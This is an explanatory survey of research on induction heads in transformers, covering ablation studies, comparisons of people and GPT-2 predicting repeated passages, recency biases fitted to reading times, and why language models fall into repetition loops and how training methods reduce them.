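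An easier strategy can also delay the formation of induction heads. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* trained transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which each token's probabilities depend only on the token before it. The models first gave every token the same probability, then learned to predict tokens in proportion to how often they had occurred in the context, much as a simple cache does. Later they switched abruptly to counting which tokens had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. The paper presents evidence that the simpler solution delayed the better one.

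### Removing induction heads from small models

The best evidence that induction heads cause the improvement comes from ablation. The Anthropic group ran more than 50,000 ablations on their models of up to six layers, removing one head at a time at many points in training. Each time, they set the head's output to zero and kept the other heads' attention unchanged.

Removing an induction head shrank the gap in prediction loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. Removing a head of another kind usually widened it, probably because the model then had to rely on copying to predict some tokens that the removed head had helped it predict. In models without feed-forward layers, induction heads accounted for almost all of the gap.

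Ablation results are harder to interpret in models with feed-forward layers. A head may affect the output through a feed-forward layer that also needs other heads, so the effects of ablating each head separately do not add up to the effect of ablating them together. When two heads do the same job, ablating only one can also have little effect because the model still has the other. The group ran no ablations on its large models, where they would have taken much more compute. It rated its own evidence as follows:

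| Claim | Small models without feed-forward layers | Small models with them | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads account for some of the use of context | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, from correlations and from how the circuit works |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, from correlations |

### Removing them from larger models

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) tests induction heads in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. About 3% of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads had a prefix-matching score of 0.3 or more, and the highest score was 0.98.

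The prompts included worked examples of each task. In the letter tasks, the model had to label a sequence "Foo" if it followed a pattern, such as X H X H, and "Bar" if it was random. In the word tasks, the label depended on the kinds of words in a pair, such as a fruit followed by an animal. Crosbie and Shutova replaced the output of the highest-scoring 1% or 3% of heads with its average over other text. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy in percent with ten examples, where guessing would give 50%.

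| Task | Unaltered | Top 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Top 3% kept, induction pattern blocked | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | 91.3 | 59.7 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5 | 67.9 | 52.9 | 58.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding (X B V B X) | 80.4 | 53.0 | 50.7 | 52.3 | 71.5 |
| Word pairs, first set | 99.4 | 96.2 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, second set | 99.4 | 94.9 | 67.2 | 81.1 | 97.7 |

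Removing about ten heads eliminated most of the model's ability on the letter tasks, which is causal evidence in a model of ordinary size. The fifth column comes from a more precise intervention, which kept the heads but blocked each token from attending to the tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to it. On the letter tasks, this did nearly as much damage as removing the heads, so most of their contribution came from the induction pattern. On the word pairs, it did only a little more than half as much damage as removal, so there the heads also contributed in some other way.

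The models could not solve the word pairs by exact copying. For example, when the final pair was "mango" and "shark", the prompt contained no example that paired "mango" with another animal, so the heads must have matched words by category to some extent. On ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova report that after they removed induction heads, the models performed little better with examples than without them.

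Kapl, Maile and colleagues reached a more qualified conclusion in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026). They distinguished induction heads from function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. When they removed heads of one kind, they spared the strongest 2% of the other. In all three models of their main comparison, removing function-vector heads damaged learning from examples more, while removing induction heads shrank the gap between early and late tokens more.

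The two results may be compatible. Earlier research by Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training. Crosbie and Shutova selected heads by prefix-matching score alone, so some of the heads they removed may also have acted as function-vector heads.

### Growing and looping a model's layers

Kapl's experiment was mainly meant to compare three ways of building a model with 36 layers of computation. The first model had 36 separate layers from the start. The second, grown model started with four layers and repeatedly duplicated a block of four, after which the copies trained independently. The third, looped model had 28 distinct layers and ran the text through eight of them twice. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

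The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did. When Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of these heads, both models lost more of their ability to learn from examples, and more of their advantage on late tokens, than the ordinary model did. In the grown model, this reliance seems to come partly from copying the heads along with the layers. Its twelve strongest induction heads descended from four heads in the original four-layer model, ten of them from just two of those four.

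The number and strength of the heads are not the whole explanation, because the looped model's strongest induction heads ended training with scores close to the ordinary model's, yet removing them did more harm. Kapl and colleagues suggest that reusing the same computations may keep solutions that depend on the context from being displaced as the model memorises facts in its weights. They had seen such a shift in a separate image-labelling task, where the grown and looped models kept more of their ability to learn labels from the context but remembered fixed labels less well.

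### Selective copying and copy suppression

Some heads that copy random tokens also do less literal kinds of matching. The Anthropic group's 13-billion-parameter model had a head that scored 0.85 on prefix matching but also helped to translate. In a German version of an English sentence, it attended to the English word whose translation came next. Another head matched lines by category. It was given lines such as "June grape: 1", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was a fruit or an animal. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often such heads do this.

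A model also has to predict a repeat only when it makes sense. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald, 2026) tested this with people and 12 language models. One text said that Lucas would move to France or Germany early in life, or Italy or France later. Readers then had to finish a list of possible destinations that began "France or Germany or Italy or". Among 119 people, 72% wrote "France". When the first text only mentioned the countries, naming France twice, 28% did.

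Most models with more than about 400 million parameters showed the same difference. In the second case, the smallest model, with 70 million, tended to repeat the last country mentioned. Boguraev and colleagues also replaced the vector at one "France" with the vector from another and found that each vector carried information about its own part of the sentence. They conclude that induction heads use this information to copy a word only where the context allows it.

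Other heads suppress copying. In its models with more than 16 layers, the Anthropic group noticed a few heads that attended to the token an induction head would pick but lowered its logit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) analysed a head near the end of GPT-2 Small that has a related effect. When earlier layers already favour a token that has occurred in the context, this head attends to that occurrence and lowers the token's logit, which makes the model less overconfident when it copies.

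Copy suppression also complicates the ablation results, because an experimenter who measures the final output can underestimate an induction head's contribution. Suppose an induction head adds 6 to the logit of C and a later head responds by subtracting 2. Removing the induction head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 4.

### Copying from far back

Because an induction head matches content, it gives the same score to a C that followed B 3,000 tokens ago as to one that followed B 30 tokens ago, provided the head can attend that far. The LSTM in the 2018 experiment could not copy like this, because copying a phrase depends on word order and the LSTM made almost no use of the order of distant words. In O'Connor and Andreas's experiments with transformers, shuffling whole sentences did far less damage than shuffling every word. We would expect this if the transformers used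 induction, since shuffling sentences leaves nearly every pair of neighbouring words intact.

A long context can still make copying harder, because every position takes a share of the attention. In the example above, a match with a score of 5 received 97% of the attention among five positions. The same match would receive only 13% among 1,000 other positions that score 0, while a match on two tokens, with a score of 8, would receive 75%. A longer match can therefore stand out in a long text where a single matching token would not. This effect depends on the length of the context, regardless of how far back the match is.

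The ablations of Kapl and colleagues suggest that induction heads stay useful throughout a long context. With 9% of the heads removed, the harm from losing induction heads kept growing with position across 4,096 tokens, while the harm from losing function-vector heads soon levelled off. The grown model, which relied heavily on induction heads, predicted the first tokens worse than the ordinary model but overtook it after about 1,000 tokens. These results don't show how far back the heads were copying from, because a later position has more earlier text at every distance, including nearby.

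A model's design can also limit how far back an induction head can copy. In the Anthropic group's larger models, some heads could attend only to a fixed window of recent tokens, and an induction head with this limit cannot use a phrase outside the window. A model whose heads can attend to the whole context may still fail on unusual text, as Godey and Artzi's full-attention transformer did when it had to repeat 1,024 random tokens. Induction heads can copy text exactly over thousands of tokens, but how reliably a particular model does this depends on what it has learned to match.

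## People and GPT-2 predicting the same repeated passage

Induction heads let a transformer finish a passage almost perfectly once it has appeared in the context. People also predict a text better when they have just read it, but they soon forget its exact words. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) gave people and GPT-2 the same repeated passages and scored their predictions of the next word.

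### The guessing task

The five passages came from transcripts of spoken stories. Each was roughly 40 to 100 words long and appeared two to four times in a row. One hundred people took part online, seeing the words one at a time for 400 milliseconds each, with a short pause at the end of each showing. About every 13 words the display stopped, and participants had ten seconds to type the next word while the last ten words stayed on the screen. Anyone who guessed wrong saw the right word before going on. Participants knew that the text would repeat, but not where.

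Vaidya and colleagues gave the same text to GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of the model. They had first trained it further on other stories so that it predicted whole words, as the people did, rather than parts of words. They then compared the model's accuracy on each word with the share of people who had guessed that word.

On the first showing of one passage, GPT-2's performance on each word correlated with people's at 0.87, so the model mostly did well on the words that people found easy. The correlation fell to 0.24 on the second showing and 0.05 on the third. People improved modestly each time, mainly on content words, because they had guessed many function words correctly from the start. The model was almost always right from the second showing on.

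These correlations partly reflect a ceiling effect. Once the model is right nearly everywhere, the correlation depends on tiny differences between near-perfect scores. The gap in accuracy between people and GPT-2 is better evidence, and the design probably made it smaller than it would be in ordinary reading. Half of each person's prompts came at the same place in every showing, so participants who guessed wrong had seen the answer by the time they were asked again. The delay between repeats was also short, since a 65-word passage takes only 26 seconds to show, plus about five stops for guesses.

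GPT-2's recall extended beyond these five passages. Vaidya and colleagues tested the model alone on 100 random passages of 10 to 570 words, each repeated up to 15 times within the model's 1,024-token limit. Its perplexity levelled off near the minimum after a few showings.

### Tracing the copying to layer 6

When a 65-word passage repeats, the word to copy is always 64 positions back. For example, the word after the second "job" is "washing", and the first "washing" is 64 positions before that "job". So an induction head should attend 64 positions back at every step. Two of the layer 6 heads that Vaidya and colleagues plotted did this, and in the third showing they also attended 129 positions back, to the first showing. Two other heads in the same layer attended only to recent words.

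GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads each. The induction pattern, averaged over the heads in each layer, became much stronger at layer 6 and was present in every later layer. This shows where copying could happen, but a head can attend to a word without affecting the prediction much. Vaidya and colleagues therefore altered the attention scores to see whether the model would behave more like people.

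### A recency bias fitted to people's guesses

Psychologists have found that human memory fades roughly as a power of elapsed time, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Vaidya and colleagues built the same curve into one layer of GPT-2. For an earlier word k positions back, they added to the attention score, before the softmax,

bias = α × k^(−exp(β)).

Each head has its own α and β, so a layer needs only 24 new numbers. When α is positive, the bias is a bonus that shrinks with distance. This has the same effect as a penalty that grows with distance, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

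Suppose an induction head gives a match 64 positions back a score of 5 and each of the 63 words in between a score of 0. Ignoring the current word, the match gets 70% of the attention. A recency bias with α = 5 and β = 0 adds 5 to the previous word's score but only 0.08 to the match's. The match then gets 40% of the attention and the previous word gets 37%.

The fitting procedure adjusted the 24 numbers to reduce the squared difference between the model's and people's accuracy on each prompted word, giving more weight to words that more people had answered. It used one passage at a time and held out 30% of that passage's prompts. With the bias in layer 6, the error fell by 52.9% on the prompts used for fitting and by 40.4% on the held-out prompts from the same passage. On the four passages that the fitting had not used, the model's correlation with people rose by about 0.2 on later showings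 and fell by about 0.03 on the first.

In layer 6, the fitted bias increased attention to the current word and reduced every other pattern that Vaidya and colleagues measured, including attention to the five most recent words. It therefore did not simply imitate fading memory. A head that attends mostly to the current word brings in little from earlier text, so the bias may have worked partly by disabling heads.

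The bias also made GPT-2 worse at predicting new stories without repeated passages. Perplexity rose by more than 40% with the bias in layer 6, about 15% in layer 9, and roughly 10% in the earliest and latest layers. Vaidya and colleagues conclude that part of GPT-2's general skill comes from its superhuman recall. But the bias also disturbs anything else the heads in that layer do, which could account for some of the increase in perplexity.

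They recommend layer 9, where the correlation with people on later showings improved most. Because they chose it after comparing all 12 layers on the same five passages, some of its advantage may be due to chance. The bias helped in every layer, including those before layer 6, which show little induction attention. Early layers may supply the information that induction heads match on, or other parts of the model may also help with recall. Either way, the experiment does not show that layer 6 in particular is the cause.

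### More readers and larger models

Five short passages and one small model from 2019 are limited evidence about language models in general. Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times*, used far more text and readers, and measured reading times instead of guesses. They tracked the eyes of 360 people as each read ten newspaper articles and then reread two of them. They also computed each word's surprisal, the loss measured in bits, with 30 models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters.

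When a model received only the current paragraph, its surprisal still predicted how long people looked at each word on the second reading, though less well than on the first. When the model also received an earlier copy of the paragraph, as the readers had, surprisal dropped to nearly zero and no longer predicted these looking times, even with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The two copies were next to each other in the model's context, whereas people read at least three other paragraphs between the two readings. Including the other paragraphs in the context gave a similar result for the smallest model.

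Current models still recall far more than people do. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tests to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated lists of up to 20 digits without error. Telling the models to imitate a person with limited memory had little effect on most tests. When the models had to answer only from notes, and could write at most four, their scores moved closer to people's, but their mistakes were different. After one wrong digit, people got the next one wrong 71% of the time, compared with 94% for the models using notes, often because the models had dropped the end of the list.

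### Making models "less superhuman"

Psychologists use language models to estimate how predictable each word is to a reader, because people spend longer on words with higher surprisal. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, argue that the models have become too good at prediction for this purpose. In earlier studies, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better, but from about 2022, studies of larger models found the reverse.

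Oh and Linzen attribute the difference between models and human readers to two kinds of memory. A model trained on trillions of words can complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", which many readers could not do. Models also recall the exact words of the current text, and the repeated-passage experiments are their most direct evidence for this. They recommend training on less text, limiting what models can retrieve from the context, and testing people on texts that vary the distance between two mentions of a name. They describe the existing evidence as observational and preliminary.

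People rarely read the same 65 words twice in a row, so a failure on repeated passages does not show that exact recall explains the poor fit to ordinary reading. The timing of changes during training gives that explanation some support. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) found that the fit to reading times peaked at about the point in training when induction heads formed, in three of four sets of reading data. But switching off heads one at a time gave mixed results, as did discouraging copying throughout training. No link between a head's copying score and its effect on the fit remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

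Another test of the argument is to weaken a model's memory and see whether it matches readers better. Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, subtracted from each attention score a penalty that grew in proportion to distance, at a different rate for each head. They measured how much a model's surprisal improved a statistical prediction of reading times that already used word length and frequency. The improvement was 2,149 points of log-likelihood for an ordinary small transformer, 2,088 when they added the penalty after training, and 2,553 when they trained a model with the penalty from the start.

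Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, also built forgetting into training but found the opposite for reading times. Their method multiplies the attention to a token d positions back by a retention value:

retention = 1 if d < E, and otherwise 1 − ((d − E + 1) / (n − E))^(1/(eα)).

In this formula, n is the length of the context, E is the number of recent tokens that the model retains perfectly, e is about 2.718 and α sets how steeply memory fades. With E = 10, α = 2 and a hypothetical context of 266 tokens, a token 10 positions back keeps 64% of its attention, one 41 back keeps 32% and one 137 back keeps 12%.

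Without the buffer, forgetting made prediction worse and caused spelling errors because it weakened the links between pieces of the same word. With a buffer of ten tokens, forgetting lowered the loss by 0.0135 for models trained on 10 million words and by 0.0207 for models trained on 100 million, which is a drop of about 2% in perplexity for the larger training set. These gains are about the size of the differences between training runs, but Thamma and Heilbron compared pairs of models with identical starting weights and training order, and the gain was consistent across pairs. The models with forgetting also chose the grammatical sentence from a pair more often, by 1.0 and 2.3 percentage points.

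The likely reason is that most links are between nearby words. Forgetting builds this pattern into the model, whereas an ordinary transformer has to learn it from the text. Thamma and Heilbron expect the benefit to disappear when models are trained on billions of words.

Yet the same models predicted reading times worse than ordinary transformers did, both for people who pressed a button to see each word and for people whose eyes were tracked. Too much training text cannot explain this, since the effect appeared with only 10 million words. The fit worsened mostly on rare words, but not because the models had memorised them and so predicted them too easily.

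The repeated-passage experiment does not contradict Thamma and Heilbron's result, because they measured only the reading of new text. Vaidya's bias made GPT-2 more like people on text they had already seen, but slightly less like them on new text. Thamma and Heilbron's result conflicts more directly with that of Clark and colleagues, though the two studies used different forgetting curves, training texts and reading data.

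*Beyond Static and Linear* (Bu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several memory limits across two model sizes and three training sets. The linear penalty beat an ordinary transformer in only two of the six combinations, and no limit produced a statistically significant improvement in any of them. The test allowed for differences between readers and between texts, which may be why it was harder to pass than the one Clark and colleagues used. Limits that depended on the words in between, rather than on distance alone, ranked first in five of the six combinations. Restricting each layer to the last two, three or five tokens made the fit significantly worse every time.

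Reading times may also depend on something other than memory. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, found that models matched reading times best at the stage of training when their predictions most resembled those based on counts of two- and three-word sequences. They point out that readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, so the eyes often have to start moving on before the brain has fully combined the word with the earlier text. On this account, reading times would reveal little about how much of that text a person remembers. Memory has much more time to contribute when people get ten seconds to guess the next word.

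## Why a repeated sentence grows more probable each time

In the guessing experiment, the researchers repeated the passages for GPT-2, but a model can also repeat itself when it generates text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) 5,000 web page openings of up to 40 tokens each. The model continued each opening for up to 200 tokens with each of several decoding methods. The paper counted a continuation as a repetition loop if it ended with three or more consecutive copies of a phrase at least two tokens long.

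The paper proposed nucleus sampling, which draws the next token only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, here 0.95. The table compares it with other methods and gives GPT-2's perplexity on each kind of text.

| Source of the text | Ends in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search with 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.48 |
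| Sampling from the top 40 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Nucleus sampling at 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 0.22% | 22.73 |

A perplexity of 1.50 means that GPT-2 typically gave its own greedy tokens a probability of about two thirds, compared with 8% for the words people wrote. Loops explain much of the difference, because GPT-2 gives the later words of a repeated phrase a probability close to 1. Beam search, which tracks several candidate texts and returns the most probable, seems to loop less than greedy decoding, but largely because wider beams produce shorter texts. Sampling from the full distribution rarely produced loops, but the text often made little sense. In a story about stranded whales, GPT-2 invented an animal called the "umidauda".

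Holtzman and colleagues also found that the probability of a phrase rose with each repetition for the vast majority of the phrases they tested, whatever their length, and even when the phrases were random. So the effect, like copying by induction heads, does not depend on the phrase making sense.

### One sentence, a hundred times

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this rise systematically in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They used a 16-layer transformer with 750 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103 with whole words as tokens. When the model continued a passage about a lunar crater by greedy decoding, it soon began repeating "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands". Only about 0.02% of sentences in WikiText-103 repeat the one before.

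Loops in generated text often contain small changes, which makes it hard to compare one copy with the next. Xu and colleagues therefore made their own repetitions. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from a collection of books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, and repeated each one 100 times in a row. They recorded the probability the model gave to every token.

Let P₀(l) be the probability of a sentence's l-th token when the sentence first appears, and Pₙ(l) the probability of the same token in the n-th repeat, given all the text before it. For a sentence of L tokens, the three measures are

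average token probability: TPₙ = (1/L) × Σ Pₙ(l)

share of tokens that gained: IPₙ = (1/L) × (number of tokens with Pₙ(l) > P₀(l))

winner rate: WRₙ = (1/L) × (number of tokens that gained and are also the model's top choice)

Suppose the four tokens of "I love oranges ." have probabilities of 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.30 at first, and 0.04, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90 in the first repeat. The average token probability rises from 0.095 to 0.46. Three of the four tokens became more probable, so IP is 75%. If the model gives some other word a higher probability than "love", only "oranges" and "." are winners, and the winner rate (WR) is 50%. The winner rate matters most for greedy decoding, which copies a full sentence only if every token is the top choice.

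After a single repetition, more than 90% of tokens became more probable in each of the three sets of sentences. All three measures kept rising with further repetitions and then levelled off. They rose fastest for initially probable sentences. When Xu and colleagues divided the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability, the groups that started higher also ended higher. Greedy decoding produces initially probable sentences because it picks the model's top choice for each token.

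This rise in probability need not be a mistake, because a sentence that has already occurred ten times in a row is likely to occur again. It is a problem when the model itself generated the earlier repetitions, which no person intended.

### How a loop becomes hard to leave

A single different token can end a loop, so whether the loop continues depends on the probability of every token in the repeated sentence. If the sentence has 20 tokens and each has the same probability p of following the earlier copy, a model sampling from its full distribution repeats the whole sentence with probability p²⁰.

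| Probability of each copied token | One more copy, full sampling | Five more copies, full sampling | One more copy, nucleus sampling at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1% | almost never | 1 to 9% |
| 0.9 | 12% | almost never | always |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% | always |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | always |

Greedy decoding would produce another copy in every row. It always picks the most probable token, so a copied token with a probability of only 0.4 is certain to follow if every other token is less probable. As long as each copied token stays the most probable, the loop continues until the program reaches its length limit.

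The last column follows from a result proved in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026). Nucleus sampling cannot leave a loop at a given token if that token's probability has reached the threshold, because the token then fills the nucleus by itself. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced to prevent loops, can therefore make a loop permanent once it is well under way. Lowering the temperature reduces the probability required. If the program applies a temperature of 0.7 before nucleus sampling at 0.9, a copied token needs an original probability of only about 0.82 to become certain.

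Full sampling always leaves some chance of escaping the loop, but self-reinforcement can shrink that chance with each copy. If the chance of escape is 18% during the next copy and halves with each copy after that, the chance of never escaping is about 68%, because the later chances add up to so little. If the chance of escape fell more slowly, to 9%, 6%, 4.5% and so on, the loop would be certain to end eventually. The probabilities that Xu and colleagues measured levelled off, so full sampling should eventually escape such loops, though it can take a long time. If each token has a probability of 0.999, the 20-token sentence recurs about 50 more times on average, which is 1,000 tokens.

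*FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) studied models with some of their weights removed, but it also found that, in an intact model, correcting two tokens near the start of the repetition could disrupt a loop. This fits the arithmetic above, in which copying is easy to interrupt only early on.

### Training the rise away

Xu and colleagues tried to remove self-reinforcement with a training method called DITTO. They take a sentence from the training text, repeat it until it fills the model's context, and train the model to give each token a lower probability than it had in the previous copy. The loss for the l-th token of the n-th repeat is

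loss = −ln( 1 − | Pₙ(l) − λ × Pₙ₋₁(l) | ).

Training treats the earlier probability, Pₙ₋₁(l), as a fixed number and changes only the later one. The loss is zero when the later probability is λ times the earlier one. With λ = 0.5 and an earlier probability of 0.6, the target is 0.3. If the model gives the token a probability of 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Setting λ to 1 would stop the probability from rising but would not lower it.

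The trained model received 10,000 more training steps, half on repeated sentences with this loss and half on ordinary text with the usual loss. The table shows the results when the models continued Wikipedia passages by greedy decoding. Unlikelihood training, an earlier method, penalises the model for giving probability to tokens that have already occurred in the context. The stronger version also penalises repeated sequences in text the model has generated. MAUVE measures how closely generated text resembles human text, on a scale from 0 to 1.

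| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Repeated sentences | Perplexity on human text | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.68 | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood, tokens only | 28.3% | 7.4% | 26.98 | 0.57 |
| Unlikelihood, tokens and sequences | 7.6% | 0.05% | 25.95 | 0.48 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.85% | 24.33 | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | – | – |

DITTO made the model less repetitive and better at predicting human text, and human judges preferred its greedy text to the ordinary model's 84% of the time. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learned to tell useful repeats, such as names, from useless ones. The stronger form of unlikelihood training reduced repetition much further, but the resulting text often had little to do with the passage the model was meant to continue.

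Xu and colleagues repeated their measurements on the retrained models. In models trained with DITTO, the probability of a repeated sentence fell quickly with each copy. In models trained with unlikelihood training, it still rose almost steadily, even though they looped less than before. A model can therefore loop less without losing self-reinforcement, perhaps because it enters loops less often.

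It was important to train the model to lower a repeated sentence's probability gradually. In one variant, the loss was zero whenever the new probability was at or below the target. The model learned to cut the probability of any repeated sentence to almost nothing after one copy, and its text got worse. In another variant, the repeated sentences filled only 150 tokens of context, and the probabilities gradually rose again in longer texts.

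How much DITTO reduces repetition seems to depend on the set-up. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, compared it with an ordinary GPT-2 model trained on the same Wikipedia text. DITTO lowered the share of repeated four-word sequences only from 32.6% to 28.3%, whereas it had halved that share in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

### Loops without a long memory

Researchers disagree somewhat about why models loop. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (Fu, Lam and colleagues, 2020) begins with a model that looks only at the previous word. Under greedy decoding, such a model must loop unless the text ends first, because with a limited vocabulary some word eventually recurs, and everything after it then repeats. For example, if "it" always leads to "but", "but" to "I", "I" to "like" and "like" back to "it", the model writes "but I like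 it but I like it" without end.

To measure how prone a model is to loops when it samples, Fu and colleagues define an average repetition probability,

R = Σ tr(B²ᵏ) / (ζn)ᵏ, summed over loop lengths k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

B is a table of the probability that each word follows each other word, leaving out the end of the text. Raising B to the power 2k gives the probability of getting from any word to any other in 2k steps, and the trace, tr, adds up the probabilities of returning to the same word. This sum is an upper estimate of the probability of going round a loop of k words twice. ζn is the average number of words that can follow a given word, so dividing by its k-th power divides the sum among the many possible paths.

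In a language of two words, if each word always leads to the other, as it might under greedy decoding, then ζn is 1 and R is infinite, because every even-numbered step leads back to the starting word. If each word has a 0.45 probability of leading to itself, a 0.45 probability of leading to the other, and a 0.1 probability of ending the text, then ζn is 2 and R is only 0.68.

Fu and colleagues use this formula to derive an upper limit on R, which grows when many words lead to the same next word with high probability. They call that next word a high-inflow word, and conclude that the repetition problem comes from language itself. They reduce repetition by merging common pairs into single tokens, so that "involved in" becomes one unit and "in" receives less inflow. On Wikipedia text, 92% of the greedy output consisted of repeated snippets. This fell to 32% with nucleus sampling and 29% with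 merged pairs, both at settings that kept perplexity near that of human text.

Human raters, however, gave greedy text, nucleus sampling and merged pairs nearly equal scores for repetition (3.34, 3.38 and 3.40), even though the greedy text repeated itself about three times as much as the others. The ratings are therefore weak evidence for any of the methods.

Xu and colleagues object that a model with a one-word memory cannot show self-reinforcement, because the probability of "oranges" after "love" would be the same the hundredth time as the first. Fu and colleagues extend their result to models with longer memories, but they assume that the rest of the context changes each probability by a small random amount that averages out to zero. Repetition breaks this assumption because it raises the same probabilities again and again. The short-memory analysis explains why greedy text can start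 to loop, but not why a sentence's probability rises with each repetition.

The claim about high-inflow words also did poorly in a later test. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, gave 17 models only the last two tokens at each step and always took the top prediction, starting from 96 random pairs. In 12 of the 13 models that allowed a comparison, the token where most runs ended was among the top 10% by inflow. But common words tend to have high inflow, and when the end token was compared with 50 others of about the same frequency, it stood out in only one of the 13 models. Loops seem to form around common tokens, and inflow adds little to the explanation beyond frequency.

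### What models learn from repetitive text

Li and colleagues trace loops to repetition in the training data. They sorted the texts in each of five collections by how many two-word sequences recurred within each text, cut each collection into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and their output was more repetitive than the text they were trained on. In Wikipedia, 3.6% of two-word sequences in a passage are repeats, compared with 47% in text GPT-2 generated with greedy decoding.

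Sorting the texts this way could also have separated tables and lists from ordinary prose, so Li and colleagues ran a test that kept the training text the same. Their method, repetition dropout, hides a random 60% of the repeated word sequences from the model's attention during training, so the model has fewer chances to learn that an earlier phrase predicts a later one. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

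| Training on Wikipedia text | Repeated two-word sequences in greedy text | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.1% | 21.98 |
| Random tokens hidden | 38.3% | 23.50 |
| Repeated sequences hidden | 9.8% | 28.26 |

This is strong causal evidence that models learn to loop from ordinary, sensible repetition. Training keeps teaching them to copy because, as the rise in perplexity shows, a model that cannot use earlier mentions predicts human text much worse, just as an LSTM did without its cache. When Li and colleagues hid earlier mentions from an ordinary GPT-2, words tied to a text's subject became noticeably less probable, while grammatical words such as determiners were unaffected.

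Li and colleagues argue that other remedies work for the same reason. Merging all the high-inflow pairs, as Fu and colleagues had done, affected 31% of the words in the training text and lowered the share of repeats from 47% to 42%. Merging only the pairs that were repeated in a passage affected 8% of the words and lowered the share to 44%. Merging an equal number of random high-inflow pairs raised the share from 47% to 52%.

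The evidence is less clear for methods that change the training objective. Several researchers blame the usual loss, which is computed one token at a time on human text and never on the model's own output. ScaleGrad, which weakens training on tokens already in the context, lowered repeats to 12.5%. Applying it only to repeated words gave 17.5%, and applying it to a random set of the same size gave 23%. Because the random set produced most of the improvement, ScaleGrad does not work only by reducing the learning of repeats. Repetition dropout keeps the usual loss and still prevents most loops, so that loss alone is not enough to cause them.

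Guan and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on 1,000 Wikipedia passages to study when models learn to repeat. Early in training, at about 90% of positions, the model's top prediction was a token that had already occurred in the passage. Predictions of new tokens became common only later. They conclude that models learn simple repetitive patterns first, and that a model whose training stops early will overestimate the probability of repetition.

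Part of the 90% reflects word frequency and is weak evidence of copying, because common words such as "the" have nearly always occurred before. But Guan and Huang's remedy gives the idea some support. They trained a model to correct for the mistaken repeats of an earlier version of itself. The share of tokens in its greedy text that had already occurred in the previous 16 tokens fell from 41% to 23%, compared with 17% in human text.

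Another of their experiments fits the training-data explanation better than their own. They trained the same kind of model on three versions of the Wikipedia text and measured how often each model looped when generating text with greedy decoding.

| Training text | Greedy texts that looped |
|---|---|
| Original passages | 60.4% |
| 30 random sentences per passage | 96.0% |
| 30 random sentences that share almost no words with their neighbours | 1.7% |

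A model trained on random sentences almost always looped, because the only pattern it could learn across sentence boundaries was that words recur. When the training sentences shared no words, the loops disappeared. Guan and Huang attribute this result to weak long-range learning, in which a model repeats sentences because it has learned few other links between them. In a separate test, their model benefited from about 160 tokens of context when predicting repeated tokens but only about 50 when predicting new ones.

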